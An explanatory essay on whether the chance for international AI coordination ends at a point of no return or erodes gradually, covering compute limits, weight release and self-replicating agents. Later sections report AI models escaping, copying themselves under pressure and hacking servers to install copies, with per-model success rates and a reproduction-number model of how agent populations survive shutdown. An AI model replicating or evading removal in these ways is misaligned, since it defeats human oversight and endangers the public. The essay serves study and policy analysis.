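# Does the chance to coordinate on AI end at a point of no return or erode gradually?

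## What the window for AI coordination is

Advanced AI comes mostly from a handful of companies in the United States and China, and no international agreement limits how capable their systems may become. In debates over AI policy, coordination means that rival states or companies agree on common limits that slow or cap the development of the most capable systems (the frontier), or steer it toward safer methods. Supporters of such limits expect future systems to bring dangers that no country can handle alone, such as engineered pathogens and AI that escapes human control. Many also worry that the chance to agree will not last.

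The coordination window is the period in which major governments could still impose and verify limits on AI development if they chose to. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the window as open if major governments that came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk would still "retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions." Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group whose researchers want a halt to the race toward superhuman AI. The test does not depend on sharing that aim, since someone who thinks limits are unnecessary today can still want them to be available in five years.

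When the window closes may depend on what counts as "sufficient" coordination. Barnett argues that a government that wants only to slow AI, or to make developers use certain safety techniques, needs largely the same capabilities as one that wants to stop it, because in each case it has to monitor large-scale training within its borders and convince its rivals that it is not cheating. Legal liability for harm, or rules that make companies report on their own safety work, need much less. So the window could close for a verified halt but stay open for these weaker measures.

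### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. It has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training is the automated process that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they take, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

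A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, by Barnett's figures, but only a few to run. If one copy needs eight chips, the hardware behind a 10,000-chip training run could host 1,250 copies, and anyone with eight chips and the model's weights could host one. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

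This is why limits on training are much easier to enforce than limits on inference. At 2025 prices, 10,000 top-end chips cost roughly $300 million. They fill a large building and draw a lot of power, and nearly all of them come from a small number of factories. Eight chips, by contrast, fit in one server. Inspectors can monitor training by visiting a fairly short list of sites, but to monitor inference they would have to consider every office and university with a rack of GPUs.

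This also means that limits must be in place before a dangerous model exists. Once one does, governments must monitor inference on small clusters as well as large ones, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to build one that could, such as a system that automates AI research. This broad definition makes the deadline earlier.

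The contrast between training and inference depends on current methods and may fade. "Reasoning" models already become more capable by running for longer, and a limit on training controls less as more capability comes from inference.

### The agreement at stake

Barnett's analysis assumes a particular kind of agreement, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. Barnett also co-wrote that paper, so the two papers are not independent.

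The agreement's core is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ceiling is low enough to ban new models trained with as much compute as some that companies have already released. People could keep using existing models.

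To make the threshold enforceable, the draft requires chips to be kept in monitored data centres. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. By a rough calculation, 16 of them running at half their peak speed would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Someone who stays small enough to avoid inspection therefore cannot train a prohibited model in any useful time, unless they find a way to link many small clusters.

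Finding the chips that companies have already bought takes police and intelligence work, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because so few plants make them. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the data centres, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later handle part of the monitoring.

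The draft also restricts some research, though its designers concede that doing so is "normally a bad idea". They argue that a compute threshold alone would become less effective as better algorithms produce the same capability from less compute. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower schemes to cover.

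Each side must also be able to check the other. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, and each would run its own verification. Other states would join over time, and anyone who built anyway would face sanctions or, in the extreme case, forcible disruption. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that a pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. They also acknowledge drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, a risk that inspections leak secrets, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

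### Feasibility and will

The window for AI coordination is open only when there is both feasibility and will. Feasibility is the technical ability to enforce limits, which means knowing where the chips are, telling training from inference, and catching violations. Will is the political readiness to adopt limits and keep to them. Either can exist without the other.

In late 2026, coordination on AI looks feasible but governments seem to lack the will, though the evidence that it is feasible is limited. Scher and colleagues judged their agreement technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. But they were judging their own design as of November 2025, and they warned that new capabilities or methods could weaken it. An event in June 2026 modestly supports the case that coordination is feasible. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar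 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, from distributing its two most advanced models to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everybody. So one government can stop a model through one company, provided that company holds the only copies of the weights. It would be much harder for two rival governments to verify each other's restraint, and nobody has tried it.

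The lack of will is easier to document. In March 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the think tank Chatham House, described cooperation on AI as apparently near impossible under present conditions. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But Euronews headlined its report on the two presidents' next meeting, in November, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers how armies use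 AI but does not limit what anyone may build.

The only example so far of will without feasibility is hypothetical. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, thousands of people download them, and the model runs on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. Every major government might then want the model stopped, but there would be no company they could order to stop it.

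Barnett's test is whether governments could coordinate on AI once they were convinced of the danger, so a present lack of will does not close the window as infeasibility would. Politics could still close it if even convinced governments would not act. For example, an economy might depend so heavily on AI that no government dared to restrain it, or the United States and China might be at war.

Not everyone accepts that a halt is feasible even now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing for a slower pace and for coordination with China on safety. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a commercial stake in the answer. His stated reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. The last two concern whether a pause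 is desirable. Only the first concerns feasibility, because rivals might not stop, and that is the problem verification is meant to solve.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international deal is likely necessary, and Lifland names the MIRI agreement as one candidate. The disagreement is largely about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, one country can perhaps slow down by itself and the window matters less, but if the work takes a decade, almost everything depends on countries coordinating while they still can.

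### Agents that no agreement binds

The MIRI draft assumes that few parties can build frontier AI, so few need to sign. Agreements among developers rest on the same assumption. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Even a binding version would cover only the systems those six companies control.

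That gap is serious because of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Once capable weights are public, thousands of firms, governments and criminals can run their own competing agents without being party to any agreement. Each also has a reason not to restrain its agents if the others don't restrain theirs. Agents that nobody runs are a more distant prospect. Barnett describes future systems that might acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some of these might spread widely and do little damage, but such a population would have no owner who could join or obey an agreement.

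### Three shapes

A graph can show how the window might close. The horizontal axis is the date, and the vertical axis is the chance that coordination would succeed if major governments began trying in earnest on that date.

If the window closes suddenly, governments' chance of coordinating stays roughly level until some event, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights, and then falls close to zero. Governments that start a month before the event have about the same chance as those that started years earlier, while those that start a month after it have almost none.

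If the chance to coordinate on AI erodes gradually, no single date marks its end. As chips spread to more owners, training gets cheaper, and more of the economy comes to depend on AI, each year of delay makes an agreement somewhat less likely or more burdensome. A late agreement would still preserve some of the benefits of coordination, but fewer the later it came.

The chance to coordinate can also erode gradually for years and then end abruptly. As training gets cheaper, inspectors can respond for a while by monitoring smaller clusters, at growing expense. If a dangerous model eventually fits on hardware too common to inspect, inspection fails altogether, even without any unusual event that year.

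A sudden drop and gradual erosion can look the same on average. Suppose the chance of success is p until the drop and about zero afterward, and the drop is equally likely to come at any moment, at a rate of h per year. The expected chance after t years is then p × e^(−ht). With p at 50% and h at 10% a year, it falls to about 30% after five years, and steady erosion at 10% a year gives exactly the same curve. But erosion lowers the chance a little every year, through many causes at once. A sudden drop removes nearly all of it in a single event, so a government that could prevent that event would keep almost all of its chance.

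## What a point of no return is

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that people trying to prevent an AI takeover should plan around the point of no return rather than the date when the takeover might happen. The point of no return is when people working to make AI safer "lose the ability to significantly reduce" the danger, which could be years before any AI holds power over anyone.

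The post began as career advice. Suppose someone plans to spend six years on a doctorate and then work on AI safety. If the outcome is settled after five years, they will finish too late to affect it, even if the takeover is ten years away. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recommends planning for any existential risk around "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the disaster. The same reasoning applies to a treaty that takes six years to negotiate.

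Kokotajlo gives three scenarios in which the point of no return comes early. In the first, a developer has built an AI more capable than people and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue what its makers intend). Others will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover may still take years, but by then only another AI could oppose it, and nobody can trust that AI either.

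In the second scenario, much weaker systems have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down, while their capabilities improve faster than safety techniques do. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people trying to reduce the risk have fallen out with each other or become worse at finding the truth.

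In all three scenarios, people could still switch off every AI system on the day they pass the point of no return. In the first, they have run out of time to persuade their rivals. In the other two, they have lost the political readiness to act.

Kokotajlo also admits that influence "might not disappear all on one day". It might disappear over several years, and the loss might already have begun. The date of the point of no return then depends on what "significantly" means. If influence falls by a steady 10% a year, half of it is left after about seven years and a tenth after about 22, and either date could serve as the point of no return. The main argument still holds, because whichever fraction one picks, people lose influence before the takeover happens, so they can't use the takeover as their deadline.

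### The falling ball

The best objection to *The date of AI Takeover* came from a reviewer during the forum LessWrong's later review of its 2020 posts. The reviewer argued in the comments that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions.

When it becomes too late to keep a falling 1 kg ball from hitting the ground depends on the strength of the net available to catch it. The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb X kg·m/s will work for the first X/9.8 seconds. (The reviewer writes of force, but the arithmetic works for momentum.) A net rated at 9.8 kg·m/s works for the first second, and one rated at 29.4 works for the first three. Because the strength of the net determines the point of no return, it would make no sense to find that point first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

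Kokotajlo agreed, but replied that the post had always tied the point to a "we", a group with some influence that it could lose. The reviewer still doubted that anyone could usefully identify a point of no return, because influence over real events is too tangled for one event to be the moment when everything went wrong. In the reviewer's view, a pessimist about AI should think that most of the chance is already gone. Some of it went when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment.

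Kokotajlo measured from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". That is the right measure for someone making a decision today, because nobody can use influence that is already gone. But a group that recalculates in 2030, when it has less influence, will get a later date than it did in 2026.

The class of interventions can also be too wide. Another commenter noted that, in principle, somebody could always type in the code of a safe superintelligence. If every physically possible act counts, there is basically no point of no return. The class therefore has to be limited to measures that the people concerned could find, afford and carry out.

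This objection makes "the window has closed" an incomplete claim. Anyone making it needs to specify who can no longer act, by what means, and to prevent what. The window still looks open for Washington and Beijing to act together, using chip inspections to prevent new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be closed if they wanted to stop people from running a model that is already on thousands of private disks. For one medium-sized country acting alone, it may never have been open for either purpose.

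Whether a point of no return has passed depends on the outcome in question as much as on who is acting. Governments that can't stop people from running a model that helps design pathogens might still prevent a pandemic, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The answer also depends on the measures available. If engineers found a better method of verification, coordination could become possible again even after it was too late for every method known before.

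Public warnings are often less specific than this. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) names an actor and a measure, and argues that governments should not wait for another warning shot. But the phrase "while we still can" does not by itself specify what would end the ability to prohibit it. Berlinski's sentence "It may already be too late", in *The Thought*, covers cyberattacks, bioterrorism, mass persuasion and autonomous weapons all at once. These threats call for different measures, and it could be too late for some and early for others.

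### Hard and soft points

Some writers on AI risk distinguish between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. The soft point comes when people could still switch them off but no longer want to, because the economy, the military, diplomacy or romantic relationships depend on them. These writers tend to expect the soft point to come first and to be about as hard to recover from as the hard one.

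OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is a small example of this reluctance. The company withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because the public liked it. That was one company's decision about one product, and a replacement already existed. Switching off systems that run a country's hospitals and air defences would be much harder.

Political will fluctuates, so a government that refuses to restrain AI this year might change its mind after an election, or after AI has put millions of voters out of work. If it can still restrain AI then, the earlier refusal was not a point of no return.

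Events in September 2026 support this reply. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The historian Ferguson (2026) observed in *AIpocalypse Now* that nearly everyone had come to agree on slowing down "almost overnight", and took this as a bad sign. World leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) welcomed those calls in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions to follow. Public statements are weaker evidence of will than binding limits would be. But if will can change this much within a few weeks, its absence at any one moment is weak evidence that it has gone for good.

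Defenders of the soft point reply that they mean a condition in which governments are so captive to AI, and to those who profit from it, that they have no independent will left to recover, not just a current lack of interest in regulating AI. That condition would be a point of no return, but it would be hard to recognise, because a captive government and an uninterested one both do nothing. An observer may not be able to tell them apart until a crisis tests them.

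A soft point may not have a date either. According to *Who Can Say No?*, organisations give control away to AI "one delegation at a time", rather than AI taking it, because they are arranged so that nobody can refuse. The paper counts people as having control only if someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did, and has something to lose by not doing so. An organisation could lose these abilities one by one over a decade without any single handover being decisive.

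The hard point is also blurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that control can become difficult even when AI can still be shut down. It says the capacity to intervene depends on several abilities, including locating the process causing trouble and isolating it from everything else. An operator with a working off switch may not know which of ten thousand agents to use it on, and switching off all of them might also stop a payment system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise holds that human control "is not a binary state", and adds that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

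The chance to coordinate can also end without reaching either kind of point. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, coordination could become infeasible long before any AI can defend itself, and while political will is at its strongest.

### Catastrophe, lock-in and high cost

A point of no return is different from a catastrophe, which is the harm itself and may come years after the point or never. If a dangerous model leaks, governments can no longer prevent others from having it, but whoever has it might never misuse it. A catastrophe can also happen while coordination is still possible and leave governments able to act afterwards.

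Loss of control is a more closely related idea, but it has no agreed meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared the definitions in the literature and found them too diverse to combine into one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would include a temporary loss, such as a company losing this ability for one afternoon. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition comes much closer to including a point of no return.

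Both definitions concern people's control over AI systems, while the coordination window is the period in which governments can still bind themselves and each other. If there were too many companies for any agreement to cover, that window could close even though every company kept perfect control of its own models.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place for a very long time, such as a dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to defeat every challenge. A missed chance for a treaty is much less final, because it removes one option and leaves most of the future undecided. Lock-in can also be a goal, since supporters of an AI agreement would like it to survive hostile governments and changes of leadership.

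A point of no return is hard to distinguish from a change that is very hard to reverse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people lose skills as they delegate work to AI and recover them orders of magnitude more slowly. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of sustained practice without AI to recover fully. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed such a society.

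In this model, return is mathematically possible, but not within the ten or twenty years that a government plans ahead. This suggests that the description of any measure should include a budget and a time limit. A limit on AI that is unaffordable in peacetime might be affordable to a frightened government willing to spend as it does in war, so the two budgets would give different points of no return.

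### Passing the point and knowing it

Once the actors, measures and outcome are specified, whether the point has passed is a matter of fact, but people may not know the answer. For example, if spies copied the weights of a dangerous model tonight, negotiators might still spend months designing a system to keep those weights secure, unaware that it was too late.

Two governments might also make the opposite mistake and give up on a halt while it was still feasible. Their pessimism could then make a halt infeasible, since neither has much reason to hold back if it expects the other to race ahead.

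Waiting for certainty is not a safe way to avoid these mistakes, because the clearest proof that a measure came too late is that it fails. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects those answers to arrive only once it is too late. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could still accept his point about timing.

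Feasibility is at least partly observable, because inspectors can count chips and test their equipment. Political will is harder to measure. According to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Kokotajlo now promotes AI 2040: Plan A, a plan to delay superintelligence, and has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. If the plan's co-author has revised that estimate so soon, nobody else should be very confident about whether coordination is still politically possible.

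### One event, several last dates

Even a single sudden event can create several points of no return, because measures differ in lead time, the time they need to take effect once started. Suppose a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model five years from now, and a measure helps only if it is working by then. The last date to start a measure is five years from now, minus its lead time. The measures and lead times below are invented for illustration.

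| Measure | Lead time | Last starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order to AI companies | 6 months | Year 4.5 |
| National register of AI chips, with inspections | 2 years | Year 3 |
| Treaty with mutual verification | 4 years | Year 1 |

The treaty becomes impossible to finish in time four years before anything visible happens. A government would have three options until year 1, two until year 3, one until year 4.5, and then none. With many more measures, and lead times spread evenly between zero and five years, the share still available at year t would be 1 − t/5, falling linearly to zero. From outside, this looks like gradual erosion, although one event causes all of it.

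If the chance to coordinate ends suddenly, governments that start a month before the event do about as well as those that started years earlier only when their measures work almost at once, such as an order to a single company. For a treaty, the chance of success collapses at year 1.

One way to tell a single event from true erosion is to ask how much time delaying the event would gain. If the developer published at year 6 instead, all three last dates would be a year later, at 5.5, 4 and 2. Under true erosion, with many separate causes, delaying any one of them would gain much less. Preparation can also gain time, but only for the measure being prepared. With publication still at year 5, if diplomats already had a text and tested inspection methods, they might cut the treaty's lead time from four years to two. That would move its last starting date from year 1 to year 3 but leave the others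 unchanged.

Nobody knows what year the weights will be published. Suppose instead that publication is equally likely to come at any moment, at a rate of 10% a year. A measure that takes L years to prepare and is started today will be ready in time with probability e^(−0.1L). That is about 95% for the emergency order, 82% for the register and 67% for the treaty. If a government plans to wait two years before starting on the treaty, the treaty's chance falls to about 55%. But if the two years pass and nobody has published the weights, the chance is 67% again, and it will seem to the government that waiting did no harm.

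## Sharp thresholds: released weights and self-sustaining agents

The two most plausible ways the chance to coordinate on AI could end suddenly both involve copying. People might copy the weights of a dangerous model to more places than any government can search, or AI agents might copy themselves at least as fast as people shut them down.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

A government that comes to regret a dangerous model can order the developer to delete it. The developer may well obey, but a rival government has no good way to check. Barnett attributes this partly to how companies train models. They run many instances of the weights on different chips and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout training, so many copies exist before the model is finished. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer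 could do that more easily than any outsider.

An inspection that finds nothing is also weak evidence when the thing is easy to hide. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has kept something forbidden, and its inspectors find nothing. If they had a 95% chance of finding a secret data centre, the government should now think there is about a 1% chance that one exists. If they had only a 10% chance of finding a portable drive, it should still think there is about an 18% chance that a copy of the weights survives, so the inspection does little to distinguish a rival that has deleted every copy from one that hasn't.

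Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", and engineers may still solve it. But a solution that relied on controlling the training hardware would cover only models trained after it was in place.

### Training, theft and publication

Governments lose control of a dangerous model in stages. After training, one company may still hold every copy, and a government can order it to stop, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The government also has to monitor what the developer runs and watch for theft, and Barnett warns that a thief may have taken the weights before monitoring began. Rival governments can no longer agree that nobody will have the model. They might still agree not to run it on a large scale, because that takes data centres that inspectors can find.

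Someone who steals weights has strong reason to hide them. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, so the victim may not notice in time to stop the transfer. Even then, there might be only one or two new holders, such as a foreign intelligence service, and a government can threaten or bargain with them. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group but would find it extremely difficult to verify that they had succeeded.

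Once a model's weights are published, there is nobody left to bargain with, because thousands of people may have downloaded them. A model that runs on eight chips would fit within the 16 H100s that the draft agreement lets people keep without inspection. Governments could lower that allowance, but would then have to search for much smaller clusters.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three of those five are developing a dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing one that can operate without people. Losing track of chips is only "difficult" to reverse, since police can still look for them. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the difference is plausible because model files, unlike chips, can be copied any number of times.

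Publishing a model's weights is therefore close to a point of no return for that model. But governments could still prevent the training of a more capable one, unless the published model makes such training much easier.

### How far open models trail

Dangerous capabilities can become public without theft, because a second developer may train an equally capable model and publish it. How soon that happens depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

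In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on its index of general capability by an average of four months since January. The lag seems longer for hacking and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the leading open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

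If these lags held, governments would have roughly half a year between the first dangerous closed model and the first open model that could match it. That is enough for an emergency order but probably not for a treaty with inspections. So it may be too late for slow measures once a developer has trained the closed model, even if the developer guards it perfectly.

The half-year lag is an average over past releases, though, so using it as a forecast assumes that nobody changes course. A company might withhold a model it considered too dangerous, or its government might forbid publication. Because one release anywhere is enough, a ban would need to cover every country with a capable developer.

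### What an agent needs to sustain itself

Unlike published weights, a self-sustaining population of AI agents would not need a person to run it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024). In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The main steps toward such a population are escaping, obtaining computing power, paying for it, and surviving attempts at removal.

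An agent gets loose when it runs somewhere that no responsible owner controls. A criminal might launch one from published weights, or one might escape from a company. Escape is a serious enough possibility that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of it, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and moved around the internet for four days, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

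The agent then needs computing power for itself and every copy. It could rent servers, persuade or pay people to buy chips, or break into other people's machines. Small models need little computing power. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware at $1 to $2 an hour for a capable model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), and $5 to $8 an hour for one with 122 billion.

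An agent that rents computing has to earn money, which it might do through legitimate online work or fraud. At $1.50 an hour, one copy costs about $1,100 a month. If the agent earns exactly that, it can keep running but can't pay for a second copy. Legitimate work may not stay profitable for long, because companies selling the same AI labour would drive the price down toward the cost of computing. An agent on stolen machines pays no rent, but the owners of those machines have a reason to remove it.

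Finally, the copies have to survive attempts to shut them down by cloud companies, police and the people whose machines they occupy. A larger population can do more work, but it also produces more payments and network traffic for investigators to notice. Some researchers think dozens or hundreds of small groups of copies, each with its own accounts and methods, could survive for a long time, as some criminal networks do. Sceptics reply that such agents would operate on the margins of society and fall steadily behind AI companies, which have far more chips.

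### What the replication tests found

Early tests measured these abilities separately. Black and colleagues (2025) built RepliBench to test whether models can obtain resources, take weights out of a secure system, install them elsewhere and stay in place. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten tries at each. An open model that Pan and colleagues (2025) tested copied itself to another machine in 70% of trials, but they had given it access to that machine. In the British institute's tests, success on self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

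Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and self-copying together. They put an agent on one server and told it to break into another and get a complete AI model running there. A run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests. Open models copied their own weights, while closed models installed an open model instead because they had no access to their own weights. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments in total.

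| Model | Weights | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
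| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all attempts. Excluding refusals is reasonable for judging what a criminal could do, since users can strip safety training from open weights, but less reasonable for judging what a model would do by itself. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B runs from about 22% to 47%.

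The copies could make further copies. In the most striking run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. The model spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help, before the researchers stopped it. In a separate series of trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third.

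All these models are now several months old. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so if open models are at most seven months behind, the best of them should have matched it by about September. That assumes the general lag in cyber skills also applies to this task, which the published figures don't show.

The test was easier than the real world. The researchers built each target machine with one simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally add. They told the agent which machine to attack. Every target had a powerful enough GPU, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the test is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and well equipped, but they did not test whether the agent could find them.

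They also measured whether models can replicate, not whether they are inclined to. Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to give them a reason to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested did so under operational pressure. But Air and colleagues note that the British institute had reported no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. For now, a population of self-replicating agents seems more likely to start with a person who deliberately launches one than with a model that has a drive to spread.

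### The reproduction number

Whether a population of agents would last depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. The population dies out if R is below 1, because each generation is on average smaller than the last, and may grow if R is above 1.

For agents that spread by breaking into machines, R is roughly the number of suitable targets a copy finds in its lifetime, multiplied by its chance of success at each. Suppose a copy succeeds 33% of the time, as in the tests, and survives for ten days, the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite. R is then about 0.5 if the copy finds one suitable machine a week, and about 80 if it finds one an hour. The tests measured the chance of success on easy targets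 but not the supply of targets, so nobody yet knows whether R would be above or below 1 for a real population.

Even above 1, a population can die out by bad luck while it is small. Suppose the number of new copies each one makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with mean R. Let q be the probability that one copy's line of descendants eventually dies out. The line dies out only if every one of the copy's "children" starts a line that also dies out, which gives the equation

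q = e^(R(q − 1)).

If R is at most 1, the only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1, which means certain extinction. If R is above 1, a smaller solution also exists, and it gives the actual probability of extinction. With R = 1.5, q is about 0.42. Ten independent copies all fail with probability q¹⁰, or about 0.00016.

| R | One copy's line dies out | All ten copies' lines die out | Cut that brings R to 1 |
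|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Certain | Certain | None needed |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.00016 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.06 | Less than 10⁻¹² | 67% |

Below the threshold, the copies eventually die out and the total damage is limited. Each copy leads to an expected 1/(1 − R) copies, counting itself, so at R = 0.9, ten initial copies lead to about 100 in all.

The formula makes two assumptions that favour the agents. First, it assumes that all copies last equally long on average, so luck affects only how many times each one reproduces. If some copies last much longer than others, more lines fail early. With exponentially distributed lifetimes, q is 1/R, so at R = 1.5 one line dies out with probability 0.67 and all ten with probability 0.017. Second, the formula assumes that the lines are independent. Real copies would share the same weights and probably behave alike, so a cloud company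 that learned to recognise one might remove them all.

Above R = 1, a release of many copies will almost certainly take hold unless something changes. This is a sharp threshold, but it is a point of no return only if defenders can't bring R back below 1. At R = 1.5, they have to cut it by more than a third. A combination of smaller measures may be enough, because their effects multiply. For example, if defenders shorten the copies' average lifetime by a fifth and lower the success rate by a fifth, R falls to 0.96. At R = 80, they would need to prevent almost 99% of copying.

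Cutting R below 1 also doesn't eliminate the running copies immediately. Starting from a million copies, the expected number would take about 130 generations to fall to one at R = 0.9, and about 20 at R = 0.5. R covers only running copies, and someone who has saved the weights on a disk can start new ones after the last has stopped.

### Extreme countermeasures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined what the United States could do alone, quickly and on a global scale if ordinary defences failed against a very capable population of AI agents. The study assumes that an AI has spread or will soon spread worldwide and threatens a catastrophe, so Vermeer considers measures that would do enormous damage.

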